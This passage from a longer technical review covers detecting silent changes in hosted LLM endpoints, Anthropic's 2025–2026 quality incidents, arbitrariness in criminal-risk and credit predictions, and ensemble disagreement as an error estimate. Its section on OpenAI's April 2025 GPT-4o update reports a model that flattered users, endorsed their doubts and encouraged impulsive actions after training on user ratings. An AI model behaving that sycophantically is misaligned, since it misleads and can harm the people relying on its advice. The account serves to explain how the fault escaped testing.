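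Other tests compare broader properties of the text, such as the range of vocabulary and the emotional tone. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) tests each of these features for a change in its distribution. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, at least one false alarm would occur 64% of the time. One of the paper's remedies is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%.

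Repeated checks over time have the same problem. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. It combines the evidence from successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. In controlled trials, it detected a change of model, quantisation or server software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

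### Tracking the probability of one token

A sampled token shows which option the model picked, but not how close the alternatives came. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to detect changes from a single token of output. Their prompt is the letter "x". They send it repeatedly, average each candidate token's log probability over the earlier requests and over the later ones, and calculate

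S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|

If the averages for three tokens change by −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, then S is 0.2.

To test how small a change this method can detect, the researchers made 58 variants of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their parameters or adding random noise. They compared three tests by AUROC, which here measures how well a test distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones.

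| Test | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Two-sample test on text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The one-token test could even detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the providers, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

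Every hour, they calculated S between two adjacent windows of 24 requests. They counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. The first limit adapts to each endpoint, so S must jump further on an erratic endpoint to count as a change. The fixed limit of 1.0 excludes small shifts on very steady endpoints. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

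Twelve standard deviations is a strict limit compared with the three common in control charts, but the tracking periods add up to 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly tests. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms.

The strict threshold also makes the live monitor much less sensitive than the laboratory test. A provider that replaced its servers gradually over a week might never trigger the monitor, because it compares each window only with the one before. The researchers found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but this rules out only large, abrupt changes that affect the first token.

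Only the providers know what they altered, so we don't know how many of the 37 detected changes were false alarms or how many real changes the monitor missed. The researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, but xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the researchers suspect a superficial change in how the system divides text into tokens.

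The method also depends on the providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests that asked its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens, which made the check more expensive there. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and return a stored answer.

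### Prompts on which two tokens tie

A test published in February 2026 needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. The model gives each token a score. If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by g, the temperature is T and the other tokens are far behind, the probability of the leading token is

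p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose the two tokens are tied, and a small change to the model moves g from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the difference reliably would take more than 100,000 answers. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. But if the leading token was already ahead by 1, its probability at the low temperature stays at practically 100%, so the answers don't reveal the change. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore extremely sensitive to small changes on tied prompts but nearly useless on all others.

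Exact ties should almost never happen, but models calculate with limited precision, and their scores fluctuate slightly between requests. The researchers tried 1,000 one-token prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. The test has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
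2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and store the frequency of each answer.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the frequencies with the stored ones.

Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. In their live trial, the researchers averaged the differences over all the prompts for an endpoint. They counted a change only if the average stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

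On a larger set of perturbed models, the new test had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. The two-sample test on text cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The live trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, recording that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a completely different model. Eight changes correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. But the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so changes may not have become more frequent.

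Leshin and colleagues obtained another confirmation after Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail replied that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier. A confirmed alarm can therefore mean either that users are getting a different model or that the same model is running on different machines.

Some endpoints are always so unstable that an alarm is only weak evidence of a model change. In November 2025, almost every check of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, detected none. Leshin and colleagues note that providers may spread requests over different kinds of hardware, which makes it hard to tell a change from constant instability.

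### The Claude faults of 2025

Providers know what they changed, so they mainly need to find out whether the changes did any harm. They usually rely on quality tests, which are sets of tasks with known answers or agreed standards. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why such tests failed to reveal three faults in the company's Claude models in August and September 2025.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server,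 so the fault affected some users much more than others.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious errors. The problem affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

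The remaining fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely ones, but a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) sometimes made it drop the most probable token. A December 2024 patch for a related problem had hidden the bug until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the patch because they thought they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected other models.

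Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. Its first public notice, which Willison (2025) quoted at the time, mentioned only 56.5 hours of lower quality in Claude Opus 4.1 and the same problem in Opus 4.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. The scores were noisy, and Claude can often complete a task despite an isolated bad token. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

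The routing fault would have been hard to find simply because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose a wrongly configured server lowers the chance of solving a task from 70% to 50%. If 0.8% of requests reach such a server, average accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. To detect that drop at two standard deviations by comparing two test runs, Anthropic would have needed more than 600,000 tasks in each run. At the peak, when 16% of requests reached such a server, average accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points. About 1,600 tasks per run would then have been enough, but only if the test requests were routed the same way as users' requests.

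A change-detection test would also have been unlikely to detect the problem in early August. Only 0.8% of requests were misrouted then, so a window of 24 requests had about an 18% chance of including a misrouted one. The token-tracking study did not include Anthropic's own endpoints, so it provides no evidence either way.

Comparing outputs did identify the compiler bug. Engineers wrote a short program that gave different results on ordinary processors and on the specialised chips. They knew the correct result, so they could tell that the specialised chips had produced the wrong one.

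Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o in April 2025

Unlike Anthropic's change to Claude, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o was meant to change the model's answers. It produced the flattering version that the Martingale Score had failed to single out. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the comparisons before its release. The update went out on 24 and 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI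 changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual quality tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the positive test results, a decision it later called wrong.

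A test for changes in the text would not have helped, because OpenAI already knew that the new version was different. The A/B test measured something more relevant, but it probably shared a bias with the training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test also used such ratings. A model trained to get good ratings is likely to do well on such a test, whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI believes that several other changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have contributed.

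OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B test results look good.

### Incidents and public trackers in 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products' settings and software:

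- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion was repeated at every later step, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
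- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

These changes did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, so sending the letter "x" to the API every hour would not have revealed them, however sensitive the test. Anthropic's staff also had difficulty reproducing the problems, partly because many of them did not use the public version of Claude Code.

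One user found signs of a decline by comparing recent outputs with stored ones. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 files from Claude Code sessions, which contained 234,760 model actions. She found that Claude had become quicker to edit files without first researching the problem, and that its reasoning was shallower. InfoQ notes that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, although the account does not verify all her claims.

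Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret than answers to fixed prompts because the user's tasks may have changed too. The recorded reasoning can also be misleading. A member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny said, in reply to a detailed user analysis, that one recent setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. If so, a user who measured the visible reasoning would have found a large but harmless divergence.

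Fortune (2026) expected Anthropic's admission to add to speculation that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally makes its models worse. Comparing outputs can't show whether a change was intentional, because a deliberate cut in computing power and an accidental bug can have the same effect on the answers.

Public trackers now run some of these checks. Leshin and colleagues publish Stability Monitor's results on the website Stability Arena, and MarginLab's tracker tests Claude Code's performance on programming tasks every day. In a discussion of MarginLab's tracker on the forum Hacker News, a Claude Code employee reported a fault in the software around the model that had lasted from 26 to 28 January 2026.

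A co-author of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, objected in the same discussion that the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks, chance alone can give the daily score a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points, so a two-day fault might have to lower the score by about ten points to stand out. Running 300 tasks five times a day would reduce the standard deviation to 1.3 points or less, but would cost 30 times as much. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier tracker, DailyBench, that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

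### Following up an alarm

Sensitive tests take few resources but respond to harmless changes. Quality tests take far more and are often too noisy to detect real faults. The size of a divergence is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of endpoints and found that it accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on a programming benchmark. Some pairs were far apart but had similar accuracy, often because both endpoints got most of the problems wrong in different ways.

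Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap test often and investigating more thoroughly when it signals a change. Stored answers make the follow-up more precise. Suppose a user has 1,000 tasks with known solutions, and the model now fails 60 that it used to solve but solves 40 that it used to fail. Accuracy has fallen by two points. If the 100 changed results were equally likely to go either way, the difference between losses and gains would have a standard deviation of 10, so a difference of 20 is two standard deviations. If the user had kept only the two overall scores, at around 70% accuracy, the same fall would be one standard deviation.

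This procedure still misses any fault that the cheap test does not detect. Users of a product like Claude Code therefore also need to run regular quality tests through the product itself, including long sessions, since the bug of 26 March appeared only after an hour's pause.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies test each update from a model provider before relying on it, as they would any other change to their software dependencies. This is easiest when the provider keeps the old version available during the test. OpenAI offered dated versions of its models in 2023, but Narayanan and Kapoor complained that it maintained them for only a few months.

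## Risk scores for people, retrained on resampled data

An organisation that trains its own model can retrain it on slightly different data and see whose predictions change. Users of a hosted model cannot do this. Courts and lenders have a particular reason to run this check, because if a prediction about someone depends on which records happened to be in the training data, the resulting decision is arbitrary, even if the model is accurate on average.

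Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how common such people are. They drew each new training set at random from the original one, with replacement, so some records appeared several times and about 37% did not appear at all. They usually trained 101 variants, each on its own resampled set, and ran them all on the same held-out people. In a demonstration on criminal records, every variant predicted that one person would reoffend, but they were evenly split on whether another would.

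### Measuring agreement about one person

Cooper and colleagues call their measure self-consistency. It is the probability that two variants, picked at random, give the same verdict about a person. (It has little in common with the language-model voting method of the same name.) Suppose that B₀ of the B variants say no and B₁ say yes. There are B(B − 1) ways to pick one variant and then another, and 2B₀B₁ of them pair a yes with a no. So

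self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 variants and a split of 50 to 51, the score is 1 − 5,100/10,100 = 0.495. With a split of 10 to 91, it is 1 − 1,820/10,100 = 0.82. If all the variants agree, the score is 1. The minimum is slightly below 0.5 because the formula never pairs a variant with itself. A score below 0.7 means that at least 19 of the 101 variants disagree with the majority.

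Self-consistency, like the spread of an ensemble's predictions, measures variance and can be calculated without knowing the outcomes being predicted. It is a property of the training procedure rather than of any one model.

### Results on benchmark data

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants scored in a Florida county, and researchers have since used them to study group disparities. Cooper and colleagues trained their own models on these records, so their results are not about the commercial score.

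With random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so chance practically decided their predictions.

Stability depends heavily on the type of model. About 54% of people scored below 0.75 with random forests and 63% with single decision trees, but only 23% with logistic regression. The average logistic regression misclassified about 33% of people, compared with 36% to 37% for the forests. Logistic regression was therefore far more stable but nearly as inaccurate, so much more of its error was common to all the variants.

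Predictions about people were more stable on Old Adult, a dataset from the 1994 American census used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Most people's predictions scored above 0.9 for stability, but men's were noticeably less stable than women's.

### Abstaining when the variants disagree

Cooper and colleagues propose that a system should make no prediction about a person whose self-consistency is below a chosen level (they use 0.75), and should otherwise return the majority prediction. With 101 variants, the system makes a prediction if 14 variants disagree with the majority (a score of 0.76) but abstains if 15 do (0.74).

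On Old Adult, a single random forest was wrong about 17% of people on average. With the rule, the error rate was 8% among those who received a prediction and would have been close to 40% among the others. On COMPAS, the system gave no prediction for 54% of people. The error rate among the rest fell to between 23% and 24%, even though at least 87 of the 101 forests agreed on each prediction.

Cooper and colleagues also tried a version that abstains less often. For COMPAS, it replaces each of the 101 variants with an ensemble of 51 models and compares the ensembles' majority verdicts. The share of people without a prediction fell to 11%, but the error rate rose to between 30% and 32%. Voting reduces disagreement between verdicts, but it also hides disagreement among the models within each ensemble. If single models split 60 to 40 over a person and their votes were independent, an ensemble of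 51 would give the majority prediction about 93% of the time. Self-consistency would rise from 0.52 to about 0.87, and the system would make a prediction about that person despite wide disagreement among its component models.

The rule can also leave one group without predictions more often than another. On Old Adult, 28% of men and 11% of women received no prediction, though on COMPAS the rates for white and non-white people were equal. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw such differences elsewhere, and they argue that leaving more of one group to some other decision process is better than making arbitrary predictions about them. Whether those people benefit depends on the other process, which the study did not examine.

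Under this rule, ensembles of decision trees abstained on 65% of applicants in a small German credit dataset and predicted good credit for at least 97% of the rest. Men and women then had almost equal error rates, but this is easy to achieve when nearly all the predictions are the same.

### How variance distorts measured group disparities

The study claims that most of the group disparities in standard research datasets nearly disappear once researchers account for variance. Researchers usually train one model, or a handful, and compare its error rates between groups. The gap in a single model combines a systematic part, which all variants share, and a random part, which differs between variants. One of the COMPAS forests misclassified 40.5% of non-white people and 31.5% of white people, a gap of nine percentage points. Other forests erred more often on white people. The gap averaged one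 point across all the forests.

That is a strong argument for training many models before drawing conclusions about disparities. It is weaker evidence that the disparities are small, because of how the study calculates some of them. Cooper and colleagues give the usual definitions, in which the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the model wrongly flagged and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it missed. In their results, however, the two rates add up to the total error rate, so both are shares of the whole group.

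The published figures are enough to calculate the usual rates. The average forest predicted that 48.0% of non-white people would reoffend. It wrongly flagged 18.0% of the group and missed another 19.0%, so 48.0 − 18.0 + 19.0 = 49.0% of the group did reoffend and 51.0% did not. The usual false positive rate is therefore 18.0/51.0, or 35%. The same calculation gives the other rates below.

| Random forests on COMPAS | Non-white people | White people | Gap (points) |
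|---|---|---|---|
| Single forest, total error | 36.9% | 35.9% | 1 |
| Single forest, false positive rate | 35% | 26% | 9 |
| Single forest, false negative rate | 39% | 51% | 12 |
| With abstention, total error | 23.3% | 23.9% | 1 |
| With abstention, false positive rate | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| With abstention, false negative rate | 27% | 54% | 27 |

The total error rates are nearly equal for the two groups, but the forests wrongly flagged non-white people more often and missed white reoffenders more often. These gaps are averages over about a thousand forests, so variance between models cannot explain them. Abstaining lowered three of the four rates, but it more than doubled the gap in missed reoffenders. The published figures are shares of the whole group, and their gaps also widened, from 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points for false positives and from 0.9 to 3.7 for false negatives.

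The claim holds up better on larger datasets. For random forests on 576,978 mortgage applications from Texas, the usual false positive rate differs between white and other applicants by about three percentage points, and the usual false negative rate differs by less than one.

Cooper and colleagues name two exceptions to their claim, Old Adult and a newer census dataset on employment. On the employment data, random forests were wrong about 24.0% of women and 19.2% of men. Abstaining lowered these error rates to 17.5% and 12.1% but slightly widened the gap. On Old Adult, the high earners whom the forests missed made up 11.6% of all men and 5.3% of all women in the published results, but far fewer women had high incomes. The usual rates, which count only people who earned more than $50,000, reverse this disparity. Among those people, the forests missed 37% of the men and 46% of the women.

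### Errors that every variant learns

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a set of models can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong. They also consider it an advantage that the measure ignores recorded outcomes, which may reflect discrimination. But the variants themselves are trained on those outcomes. The COMPAS data count a new arrest as reoffending, and arrest rates often differ between groups for reasons other than crime rates. If the police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood, all 101 variants will learn to score its residents as riskier. Their predictions for those residents will match both each other and the recorded outcomes, so neither a self-consistency check nor an ordinary accuracy test would detect the error.

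Better outcome records reduce this problem. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It rates prisoners as low, medium or high risk from 43 facts about them, and staff consider the rating when they advise on parole and prison conditions. The researchers counted someone as reoffending only if they committed a crime within five years of release and returned to prison for it. They wrote a program that applies the legal rules, checked its labels against those of specialists, and ran it on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, which gave them 17 times as much data as the tool's current training set.

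The existing tool missed 84% of those who reoffended among the 1,881 people released in 2019. Its accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 71% for a model that would predict that nobody reoffends.

### Equally accurate models and RisCanvi

Singh and Castillo trained replacements for the tool and compared the predictions of the best ones. Many models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's a Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Unlike Cooper and colleagues' variants, these models must be nearly as accurate as the best one, but they need not come from resampled data.

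The theory allows equally accurate models to disagree a great deal. Suppose that three models are each wrong about a third of people. If they err on different people, everyone is misclassified by exactly one model. Two of the three possible pairs then disagree about each person, and average self-consistency is only 1/3. If the models all err on the same people, it is 1. Singh and Castillo derive the lowest possible average for any number of models. For K models that misclassify each person μ times on average, where μ is a whole number, it is

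minimum average self-consistency = 1 − 2μ(K − μ) / (K(K − 1))

A small correction applies if μ is not a whole number. In the example, K = 3 and μ = 1, which gives 1 − 4/6 = 1/3.

The researchers collected 78 scoring formulas with similar accuracy and similarly low group disparities. The formulas gave quite different weights to the same facts about a prisoner, but two picked at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. If the formulas were wrong about 35% of people, as the researchers' models were before they searched for lower disparities, the lowest possible agreement between two picked at random would be about 54%. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

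This high agreement suggests that the predictions are not very arbitrary, but it is little evidence that they are accurate. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If each model misclassifies 35% of people and the two disagree on 9%, then both misclassify the same (35 + 35 − 9)/2, or roughly 30%, of people. Singh and Castillo attribute the high agreement to this overlap between the models' errors.

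The results also conflict less with those from COMPAS than they seem to. All 78 formulas are simple sums learned from the same training records, whereas Cooper and colleagues resampled the data and found the most disagreement among tree-based models. The formulas also had to meet constraints, such as never raising a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation. Resampling the Catalan records would probably have produced more disagreement.

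### The lowest-risk policy

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 formulas assigns, instead of abstaining. The system then flags someone as likely to reoffend only if every formula does. They base this on the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. The policy works like an automatic successful appeal for prisoners, who normally cannot see the formula, let alone find an equally good one that would have given them a lower score.

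| Model, tested on people released in 2019 | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged, of those who did not reoffend | Missed, of those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single new formula, before the search for lower disparities | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 formulas | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people than the single formula, but missed about 77 more who reoffended. The largest difference in false positive rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality was only 0.5 points.

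All the formulas tended to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrects this, so part of the policy's success has little to do with disagreement. The formulas overestimated risk because about 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, against 29% of those in the test. Nobody can confirm that a person has gone five years without reoffending until the five years are over, so the training data for the later years included only people who had already reoffended. Raising the threshold of a single formula might have achieved much the same. The policy also depends on how many models the prison service collects, because each additional one can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it. Singh and Castillo found that when they admitted less accurate models, the policy's group disparities were no longer comparable to those of the best single formula.

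### Decisions that flip when a model is updated

Organisations also replace their models over time, which changes some people's predictions even if nothing about those people has changed. Churn is the share of predictions that differ between the old model and the new one. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy and a replacement with 91%. If the new model corrects the old one's errors on 1% of cases and makes no new errors, churn is 1%. With the same accuracy figures, churn is 19% if the new model corrects all of the old errors, which affect 10% of cases, but makes new ones on another 9%.

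Churn complicates any comparison with a person's earlier score. Singh and Castillo point out that a prisoner assessed by different models in consecutive reviews may make progress that the score doesn't show, because the new model gives less weight to the things that improved.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues asked whether an organisation can tell, before updating a model, which people's predictions will flip. They trained neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data using different random seeds, and marked every case on which similarly accurate networks disagreed. They then simulated a large update, in which the training data doubled, and a small one, in which it grew by about 5%. With ordinary networks, the large update flipped 4% to 6% of predictions and the small one flipped 1% to 3%.

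Across the datasets and two kinds of network, the marked cases included 73% to 91% of those that flipped in the small update, but only 44% to 68% in the large one. The marks are still informative. In the credit data, ordinary networks disagreed about 5.3% of cases, and the large update flipped 5.0%, of which 47% had been marked. A marked case therefore had about a 44% chance of flipping, compared with 3% for an unmarked one. (The mortgage results are harder to interpret. They imply that 68% of the flips were among the marked cases, although on average the flips were twice as numerous as the marked cases.)

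The marks understandably work less well for large updates, because comparing networks trained on the same data with different seeds measures how much predictions depend on chance in training, not how new data will change them. Some of the unmarked flips may be improvements. If a lender learns from another year of repayments that a certain kind of applicant is safer than it thought, the predictions for those applicants should change, even if the old models' predictions closely matched.

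Similarly accurate networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty disagreed with each other on 10% to 14% of cases, compared with 2% to 5% for ordinary networks. Their uncertainty estimates helped identify which of their own predictions would flip, but not which of the ordinary networks' predictions would.

### Sending unstable cases to experts

Abstaining is useful only if somebody else can make a better decision. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested how well disagreement identifies the cases that an expert should review. Their score combines two kinds of perturbation, one of the model and one of the input:

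score = |average probability − ½| − average change in probability when the input changes slightly

For example, if the ensemble's average probability is 0.9 and small changes to the input move each model's probability by 0.05 on average, the score is (0.9 − 0.5) − 0.05 = 0.35. Cases that score below a chosen threshold go to an expert. Unlike a count of verdicts, this score distinguishes an ensemble whose models all output 51% from one whose models all output 99%.

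In their main example, the researchers trained 100 similarly accurate language models to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. They set the threshold so that the share of cases sent to experts would exceed the ensemble's error rate by at most 15 percentage points. About 40% of the wrong predictions went unreviewed with a single model, 25% with three models, and 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten models. The ensemble was wrong about roughly 17% of the sentence pairs, so experts might have to review almost a third of all pairs, and two or three errors in every hundred pairs would still get through.

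The study assumes that the expert always gives the correct answer. This is reasonable for sentences of text, but nobody can tell from a prisoner's file whether he will reoffend. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate that risk. Sending unstable cases to such experts could replace arbitrary errors with systematic ones.

### Audits that depend on the arithmetic

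Predictions can change even when nobody retrains the model. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the models, records and decision thresholds fixed and changed only how computers carried out the calculations. The study used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions, and its models included two language models that classified people from written descriptions.

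All 204,204 of the smaller language model's decisions were the same with strict 32-bit arithmetic on three graphics processors as with more precise 64-bit arithmetic. A common shortcut that rounds numbers before multiplying them changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, all close to the threshold. Only about 22 decisions changed on both, so which people were affected depended partly on the hardware. A system that also stored the model's parameters in 8 bits changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%.

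Changes this small seldom affect the result of a fairness audit, which compares whole groups. The rounding shortcut changed none of the verdicts in the audits as Zhang and Chu had planned them. The 8-bit system changed one, in an audit of the larger language model, which predicted whether people had a job. With 32-bit arithmetic, the model selected 45% of people, and the gap between men's and women's selection rates was 5.7 points, above the researchers' 5-point limit. The 8-bit system selected 54%, and the gap fell to 4.2 points, so it passed. But when Zhang and Chu made it select as many people as the 32-bit model had, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed. The pass therefore depended on selecting more people and doesn't clearly show that the 8-bit system was fairer.

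No change in arithmetic altered a verdict under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's. Every pass-or-fail verdict that did change at the planned thresholds might also have changed with a different sample of people. For the smaller language model and two simpler types of model, the margin of error included the limit in 17 of 60 audits. The verdict changed in six of those 17 and in none of the other 43.

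Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors list the acceptable hardware and number formats in advance, run the model at least twice under each, and report the range of results separately from the sampling error. The auditor should choose the list, because a company could leave out the configurations under which its model fails.

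## Disagreement between identically trained networks as an estimate of error

Retraining a risk model shows which predictions are unstable, but the amount of instability can be a poor guide to how often the model is wrong. Two of the Catalan risk formulas disagreed about only 9% of prisoners, although each probably misjudged a third of them. In contrast, two image-classifying neural networks trained in the same way tend to disagree about roughly as many images as each gets wrong. Their disagreement rate can therefore serve as an estimate of their error rate, and measuring it requires no labels.

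### Two networks, one set of training images

Nakkiran and Bansal reported this pattern in 2020 for pairs of networks trained on separate sets of images. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that it nearly holds even when both networks are trained on the same images and differ only in their random seed. The seed sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training images.

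In one experiment, the researchers trained a standard network, ResNet18, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. They varied one or two sources of randomness at a time and averaged the results over 100 networks.

| What differed between the networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
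| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Two networks that each get 33.7% of images wrong could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 67.4% of images, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The networks' disagreement was within about three percentage points of their error, even though networks that have learned from the same images might be expected to make nearly identical mistakes.

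Jiang and colleagues found similar results with photographs of house numbers and with a 100-class version of CIFAR. Disagreement also tracked the small changes in error caused by altering a network's width, depth or training settings, so a developer without labels could use it to choose between designs. But the estimate is less precise than it appears in the table. When only the seed differed, the error on CIFAR-10 was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so a disagreement of 20% could mean an error of 26%.

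### Why the two rates can be equal

The explanation is calibration. Imagine a large ensemble of such networks, and take all the images that 80% of the members call a cat and 20% call a dog. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and the rest are dogs. A member picked at random for each image will call some cats dogs and some dogs cats, so

error = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

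Now pick two members at random. They disagree if the first says "cat" and the second "dog", or the reverse:

disagreement = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

In a calibrated ensemble, a member's error rate equals, on average, the rate at which two members disagree, because the true label is distributed like another member's prediction. With two classes, among the images that a share q of the members classify as "cat", a share q are cats, so both rates are 2q(1 − q). The proof by Jiang and colleagues applies this reasoning to each value of q, averages over all the images, and extends the result to more than two classes.

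The disagreement rate estimates the error of a typical member, not of the ensemble's majority vote. In the example, the majority vote is always "cat" and is wrong only 20% of the time.

Now suppose that only 30% of the images are cats, while the members vote as before:

error = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

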